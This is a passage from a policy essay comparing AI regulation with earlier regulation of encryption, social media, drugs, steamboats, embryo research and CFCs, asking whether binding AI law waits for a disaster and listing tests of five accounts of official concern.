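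Nobody had shown that the officials' fear was mistaken. Criminals do use strong encryption, and police forces still complain about it. But banks and shoppers needed it too, and the controls were costing American firms sales. This supports the view that official concern gives way to commercial interests, although the controls were also failing to keep encryption from anyone determined to have it.

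Governments would have the same difficulty with an AI model once its developer published the weights. Before then, they have more control than they had over encryption, because one programmer could write PGP but only a few companies can train a frontier model.

### What ended the restraint

Lawmakers had started work on several of the past decade's internet laws before the scandals that people often use to explain them.

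| Law | Event that people often credit | When the work began | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Snowden's disclosures, June 2013 | Proposal, January 2012 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| German Network Enforcement Act | Election interference, 2016 | Talks with companies, September 2015 | €50 million |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | Election interference and Cambridge Analytica | Proposal, December 2020 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
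| UK Online Safety Act | Harm to children, especially Molly Russell's death in November 2017 | Strategy paper, October 2017 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Australian age limit | Harm to children | 2024 | A$109.2 million |

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting data from American internet companies and secretly working to weaken commercial encryption, so it had not entirely accepted its defeat of the 1990s. The European Commission had already proposed the GDPR, which controls how organisations use personal data, but heavy lobbying had slowed the bill down. Snowden's disclosures helped its supporters strengthen it and probably sped it up. In March 2014 the European Parliament backed the bill by 621 votes to 10, including a clause restricting the transfer of Europeans'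 data to foreign courts and authorities.

Germany first acted on social media because of abuse aimed at refugees. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, began by asking companies to remove illegal posts voluntarily. A test commissioned by officials in early 2017 found that Facebook had removed 39 per cent of the illegal posts that users reported and Twitter 1 per cent. That June, parliament passed a law that gave large networks 24 hours to remove plainly illegal material. Russia's interference in the American election of 2016 added to the pressure, because Germany was to vote in September 2017. But Maas turned to binding rules mainly because voluntary removal had failed.

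The DSA has since replaced most of the German law, and it was influenced more by Russian propaganda in 2016. Facebook told Congress that as many as 126 million Americans may have seen posts from a Russian propaganda group. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and children. The AI Act later imposed a similar duty on makers of models with "systemic risk".

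Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users and used it to target voters. The scandal broke in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect. The EU had adopted the law two years earlier, so the scandal did not cause it, though people sometimes assume it did. The scandal did show why the GDPR's larger fines were useful. Britain's data regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the most the old law allowed. The GDPR's maximum of 4 per cent of turnover would have been about $1.6 billion, based on the company's 2017 turnover.

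Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, died after seeing a great deal of material about self-harm on Instagram. Ministers had already promised an online safety law when her father spoke publicly about her death in January 2019, but the case strongly influenced what they put in it. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, the day of Sunak's speech on the dangers of AI. In November 2024, Australia's parliament took only about a week to pass a bill requiring platforms to keep out children under 16, although researchers still disagreed about how much harm social media does to teenagers.

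### Fines and unpaid fines

The GDPR has led to larger fines than any of these other laws. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies might obtain it, a danger Snowden had exposed ten years earlier. The same regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*.

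In November 2026 Italy's regulator fined Meta €805 million because the Facebook app on Android used a single permission request to gain broad access to people's photos. The fine was 0.47 per cent of Meta's worldwide revenue, according to Engadget's *Italy orders Meta to pay $887M for not obtaining specific consent*. Rijo (2026), in *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows*, explains that the regulator started from €700 million and added €105 million for Meta's conduct. Even this fine was only about an eighth of the legal maximum of €6.84 billion, and Meta can halve it by complying.

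The European Commission has been slower with the DSA. By 3 December 2026 it had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. These were the Chinese online retailers AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million), and Elon Musk's network X (€120 million). Stan (2026) reports in *AliExpress fine* that AliExpress had failed to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. The two largest fines thus did not concern elections or children. The Commission says that its decisions must survive in court and that it would rather get companies to improve than punish them. That week it dropped one case against Meta in return for concessions and, in another, accused the company of doing too little about scam advertisements.

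Britain has fined mostly small companies and collected very little. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee from the official in charge at the regulator Ofcom, reports 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, a combined £135,000, or about 2 per cent of the total. Most of the others are based abroad and have no British assets that Ofcom could seize.

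Some of the pornography sites have introduced age checks and others have blocked British users, so fines can change behaviour even when they go unpaid. Ofcom has also begun to confront larger firms. In October it opened an investigation into Meta, and the High Court rejected challenges by Meta, X and TikTok to Ofcom's demands for information, as Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) reports.

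Australia's regulator found in July 2026 that most underage users had been able to keep their accounts or open new ones. The government has since doubled the maximum penalty. In October the communications minister said she expected the regulator to sue over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*.

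By far the largest sums come from the United States, which has no comparable national law. On 21 October 2026 a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica. The Associated Press's *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026) reports that Meta had agreed in August to pay nearly all the other states $18 billion over harm to children's mental health, though another report gives $17.1 billion. New Mexico relied on ordinary consumer protection law. Section 230 did little to protect Meta because the jury had found it liable for its own misleading promises about privacy, not for what its users posted. Meta says it will win on appeal, and a higher court may well reduce the penalty.

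### The social media mistake

At the Senate hearing with Altman in May 2023, after his remark about Congress's failure on social media, Blumenthal said that Congress now had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". A month later he and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill to deny Section 230's protection to companies whose generative AI caused harm. Hawley warned against making "the same mistakes with generative AI as we did with Big Tech". In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, but an objection from Ted Cruz, another Republican, was enough to stop it.

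Congress has not yet corrected the original mistake either. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal wrote with the Republican Marsha Blackburn, would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect children from harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it overwhelmingly in 2024, but the bill then stalled, according to Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026). In June 2026 the House passed a version without that duty, and at the end of September Senator Rand Paul blocked the Senate's version. He argued that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid being sued, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

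The memory of social media had a clearer effect in 2025, when Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Blackburn withdrew from compromise talks with Cruz and led the effort to remove the measure. She said Congress could not block the states until it had passed laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Nearly every senator then voted with her, so the regret that Blumenthal voiced in 2023 helped preserve the state laws, although it did not produce a federal AI law.

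British ministers have applied the lesson of this restraint to social media but only partly to AI. In November 2026 the online safety minister, Ian Murray, said that the online world "has been left to police itself for too long", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). Two weeks later Burnham was still relying on frontier AI companies to cooperate voluntarily.

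Social media harmed children, privacy and perhaps elections, but no serious politician thought it might end civilisation. The comparison with social media explains why legislators were impatient to act on a new technology in 2023, but not why officials began to talk about extinction.

### What restraint may have bought

Cruz and other opponents of AI regulation draw the opposite lesson from the 1990s. They credit Clinton's restraint with making the United States home to the world's largest internet companies, and they want the same policy for AI. The 1997 framework predicted that online commerce might reach tens of billions of dollars by 2000, which is tiny by today's standards. Section 230 probably helped, because a start-up that hosts millions of users' posts could not afford to defend a lawsuit over each one.

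Regulation can also do harm. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but probably not all.

Restraint cannot fully explain the success of American internet companies. The United States also had a huge single market, plentiful investment, leading universities and a network that its government had paid to develop. Europe exempted websites from most liability in 2000 but did not produce an equivalent of Google or Facebook. China produced very large internet companies under heavy censorship, although it also kept out many of their American rivals.

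The industry's growth has also made it harder to control, as Collingridge would have predicted. New Mexico's penalty is five times the $5 billion that federal regulators imposed on Facebook in 2019 over the same scandal. But Meta is worth nearly $2 trillion, and an analyst told Reuters that the penalty was unlikely to affect the company's value much, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026).

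## Does binding regulation wait for a disaster?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive. The five accounts of official concern disagree about this. If officials respond to what AI systems can do, or to advocates, warnings should sometimes lead to laws even without an accident. If their concern is shallow, they probably won't impose the cost on companies until people have died.

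The table compares AI with earlier technologies by listing the first warning to reach the public or a head of government, the first official body to deal with the technology or its dangers, and the first lasting duty with a penalty for breach.

| Technology | Expert warning | Official body | Binding duty | Recognised harm | Years from warning to body, duty and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1939, Einstein's letter | 1939, Roosevelt's board | 1946, Atomic Energy Act | 1945, Hiroshima | 0, 7, 6 |
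| Civil nuclear power | 1956, advisers' doubts about the Detroit reactor | 1946, Atomic Energy Commission | 1954, reactor licences | 1979, Three Mile Island | −10, −2, 23 |
| Genetic engineering | 1974, Berg's committee | 1974, NIH advisory committee | 1976, NIH guidelines | None of the kind feared | 0, 2, none |
| Internet | 1967, Willis Ware's paper on the security of shared computers | 1988, a government-funded emergency team | 1998, US law on children's data | 1988, the Morris worm, which disabled thousands of computers | 21, 31, 21 |
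| AI | 2023, the statement on extinction | 2023, British taskforce | 2024, EU AI Act | 2026, attack on Hugging Face | 0, 1, 3 |

Governments waited for harm before passing binding law in two of the five cases. Subtracting the last number in each row from the middle one gives the years from harm to law, and a negative result means the law came first. The law came one year after the harm for nuclear weapons (7 − 6) and ten years after it for the internet (31 − 21). It came 25 years before the harm for civil nuclear power (−2 − 23) and two years before it for AI (1 − 3). Governments regulated genetic engineering without any such harm.

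Five cases are too few to establish a rate, and some of the dates are debatable. The NIH guidelines were a condition of funding, not a law. Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, was worried about private data, and nobody in 1967 foresaw social media. Congress required reactor licences before there were any private reactors to warn about. For AI, the reporting duty Biden imposed in 2023 came before the European law but lasted only fifteen months.

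### Where the clock starts

Experts were warning about AI long before 2023. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the danger of losing control of machines cleverer than people. If the count starts in 2014 instead of 2023, the wait for a binding duty on AI was 10 years instead of 1. A 1-year wait is shorter than the one for genetic engineering, but a 10-year wait is longer than the one for nuclear weapons, and only the internet took longer.

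That ranking is unfair to AI because it compares an early warning about AI with later warnings about the other technologies. Biologists and physicists had early warnings too. Pollack told Berg to stop in 1971, and Szilárd applied for his patent in 1934.

| Clock starts with | Genetic engineering | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early warning | 5 years (1971–76) | 12 years (1934–46) | 10 years (2014–24) |
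| A later, more influential warning | 2 years (1974–76) | 7 years (1939–46) | 1 year (2023–24) |

On a like-for-like count, then, AI ranks in the middle or first for speed of regulation. Even this count is generous to governments in one way, because anybody could buy Bostrom's book, whereas Szilárd's patent was secret. A less favourable count could start in 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about keeping an "ultraintelligent" machine under control, which would make the wait 59 years, the longest of all.

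A delay that was tolerable for the internet may also be too long for AI. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) notes that new institutions eventually made earlier upheavals governable, but thinks that treaties like those used for arms control may be too slow for software that spreads easily once its weights are released.

The date of the first harm also depends on what counts as harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares rival definitions of an "AI incident". The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes near misses, while recent regulations tend to use narrower categories of actual harm. If any death counts, AI had caused harm by March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the European law came six years after that death. If only a catastrophe counts, the first harm has not happened yet. The law firm Baker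 Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), wrote in November that the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories had caused neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion.

### Poisoned medicine and exploding steamboats

American drug regulation is the classic case of a law passed only after people died. A bill to replace the weak food and drug law of 1906 spent five years in Congress. It did not pass even after officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put together an exhibition of dangerous and fraudulent products that were legal to sell. A reporter called the exhibition "The American Chamber of Horrors". According to the FDA's *Part II*, it included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a tonic containing radium.

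In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which the law did not require. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the remaining bottles. They had legal grounds to seize them only because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no grounds to seize it. On 25 June 1938 President Roosevelt signed a law requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

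The same thing happened in 1962, though most of the victims were abroad. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had not approved it for sale in the United States, but about 20,000 patients there had taken it in a loosely supervised trial, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Senator Kefauver already had a drug bill, which was largely about prices. Congress rewrote it, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. Companies now had to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, as University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* explains.

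But thalidomide did work as a sedative. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* reports that experts think the FDA would probably have approved it even under the new law. Kefauver's bill was available when people wanted action, and that mattered more than whether it would have prevented this disaster.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls this pattern the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event stirs up the public and politicians respond with regulation. This narrative is the main rival to the theory of regulatory capture.

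But a tragedy does not guarantee a good law. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, gives the example of American steamboats. In April 1838 the boilers of the Moselle exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people were killed or went missing. Congress required inspections that year but did not define what counted as safe. In 1852 at least seventy people died when the Henry Clay was wrecked during a race on the Hudson. Congress passed a stricter law 33 days later that required boiler tests and pilot licences, but it did not ban racing and left inspection to local officials. In 1865 the Sultana, which was overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,700 people. It took Congress three laws and 33 years to create a central inspection service, in 1871.

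### Embryos and the ozone layer

Britain passed a law on embryo research without a disaster to prompt it. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born healthy in 1978. By the early 1980s many people wanted to ban experiments on human embryos, and according to Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority Fit for Purpose?*, the government set up a committee of inquiry partly to avoid a ban. The committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, reported in July 1984. It accepted that embryos deserved some legal protection but recommended allowing research under strict control, up to 14 days after fertilisation.

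Parliament took another six years. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients campaigned hard, and in 1990 Parliament chose regulation instead. The 1990 law made it illegal to create or keep embryos outside the body without a licence, according to the explanatory notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008). Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* reports Peter Braude, a professor of obstetrics, as saying that the law was never meant to hold back research or treatment.

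This was possible partly because the objection to embryo research was moral, so nobody had to wait for evidence of injury. Researchers also had a strong reason to want a law, because the alternative was prohibition. AI companies have not faced a serious threat of prohibition, though Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would become one if it gained support.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, falls between these cases. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, based on theory and laboratory work. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the treaty, agreeing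 to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

At that point scientists could measure the hole but had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused it, and doctors could not attribute any patient's skin cancer to the hole. The negotiators had other advantages. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, accepted international limits in 1986 because it expected to develop substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and allowed members to tighten the limits as they learned more, which they did in 1990 by agreeing to phase the chemicals out.

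Frontier AI also comes from a handful of companies, but there is no safer substitute that would let them keep the same profits.

### Who wanted the law

In most cases where rules came early, the people who had to obey them had some reason to accept them. Biologists wanted to resume their experiments without provoking Congress. Embryo researchers wanted protection from a ban. Power companies needed licences to enter a field the state had closed to them, and DuPont hoped to sell the replacement for its own product. Drug makers and oil shippers had no such reason, and governments passed laws to regulate them only after people had died or oil had washed onto beaches.

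Europe's AI Act fits this pattern less well, because it passed before any disaster had happened, even though many companies disliked it. But most of the companies that would bear the cost were American.

A disaster might do little to bring about binding regulation if companies or countries are racing each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race mathematically. Each competitor compares the value of leading with the value of following. A catastrophe would harm both sides equally, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe takes 40 from everybody. The winner ends up with 60 and the loser with −40, so the gap is still 100. Raising the harm to 80 after a frightening accident does not change the gap. If each side also believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the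 accident makes both sides hurry.

The model's conclusion depends on competitors suffering the catastrophe whoever wins. If stopping would make the catastrophe less likely, its harm no longer cancels out when they compare stopping with continuing, and a worse accident gives them more reason to stop. In the model, a severe enough accident could also lead governments to make developers liable for damage, which would change the calculation, as it did for oil companies after the Exxon Valdez spill.

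### RAND's rule

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (RAND, August 2024), Vermeer compared AI with four technologies to find out which form of control suits which kind of technology. The first four columns below give his ratings, and the last applies the same criteria to frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI |
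|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to security or safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes for cyberattack, disputed for loss of control |
| Civil and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expensive to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No | Yes |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes for chips, no for copied weights |

Vermeer rated genetic engineering as it stood at the time of the Asilomar conference, so he recorded no military use, despite the Soviet weapons programme. He rated the internet as safe because its early developers foresaw few risks to human life.

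From these cases he derived a rule with three parts:

- If AI is very dangerous and expensive, and depends on things that inspectors can count, governments could use an international system like the one for nuclear technology. They would first have to agree on the danger.
- If AI poses little risk, they could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet.
- If AI is dangerous but cheap, they should build shared norms with researchers and companies, as with genetic engineering. He warns against copying the failed export controls on encryption.

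Training frontier AI is expensive and requires scarce advanced chips, so it meets the conditions on cost and physical inputs for nuclear-style control. But the cost of training a model to any given level falls quickly. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Inspectors could therefore watch the most advanced models for some time, while models that were recently at the frontier move into Vermeer's cheap and dangerous category.

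AI clearly fails one condition, agreement about the danger. In 2024 Vermeer thought scenarios of AI catastrophe were less detailed and rigorous than those for nuclear war. Evidence about cyberattacks has improved since then, but the American president has called warnings about AI a hoax, and the United States and China have agreed only to talk. Vermeer also thought an "IAEA for AI" would have to assure other countries of a share in the benefits. Hatz reports Boudreaux's similar point that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The American government has told its Super Intelligence Force to preserve America's lead.

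Vermeer's rule therefore does not cover frontier AI, which is expensive and controllable but whose danger is in dispute. For this case, the European Union and California have chosen to require model testing and incident reporting. This is sensible, because these duties cost fairly little if the danger is imaginary and help to show whether it is real. Vermeer expected a moratorium on AI research to fail without more agreement. He said an incident that made the public "starkly aware" of catastrophic risks might change this, but only if trusted organisations existed to turn the alarm into rules.

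### The next two years

Events between now and the end of 2028 should help distinguish between the five accounts, if people say in advance what would count against each.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials respond to what AI can do | New duties within months of a convincing test or incident, covering the danger shown and every developer with a similar model | State testers report a serious new danger and governments do nothing for a year |
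| Advocates and companies set the agenda | Laws that closely follow their drafts | Congress passes a strict law that the leading companies jointly oppose and advocates did not design |
| Officials follow voters | Laws on data centres, jobs and children first, with most activity before the election of November 2028 | Congress regulates frontier models first, while voters' priorities stay the same |
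| It is a technology panic | Tests find models less dangerous than officials feared, and concern fades | Independent tests keep finding more dangerous abilities, or a predicted harm occurs |
| Concern is shallow | Governments delay, weaken or fail to enforce duties that hurt their own leading companies | The EU restricts a European model, or the United States and China accept binding limits, without a disaster |

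Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. If that bill becomes law and the frontier AI bills die, the account based on voters will look stronger. The main House bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators (67 − 56) and up to 31 Republicans in the House (290 − 259). If the frontier AI bills fail, the reason could therefore be the president's opposition more than shallow concern in Congress.

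The text of any law will offer some evidence of who influenced it. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. The draft would also override some state laws. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would do the same and would impose a duty of care on AI companies. If Congress adopts Anthropic's thresholds and overrides the states, critics who suspect regulatory capture will have a good case.

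Advocates and companies also increasingly want different things, so their influence is easier to tell apart. No leading company has asked for a halt to all frontier AI development, but in December a new group called Irreplaceable started a campaign for one. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and costs at least $1 million, according to the Associated Press.

State legislatures may provide a clearer test than Congress, because Trump cannot veto their bills. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more states in November. If several of those states copy California's or Illinois's law before anyone has been hurt, it will be hard to argue that frontier AI laws require a disaster. Some may prefer a milder law like Connecticut's, which Tam describes as limited to internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

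If government attention to AI faded, that by itself would prove little, because people who think the concern was a panic and people who think officials never cared much would both expect it. A large disaster would be even less informative, because under nearly every account governments would pass laws after one. The most useful evidence would be what governments do over two years in which AI systems keep improving and nobody is badly hurt.
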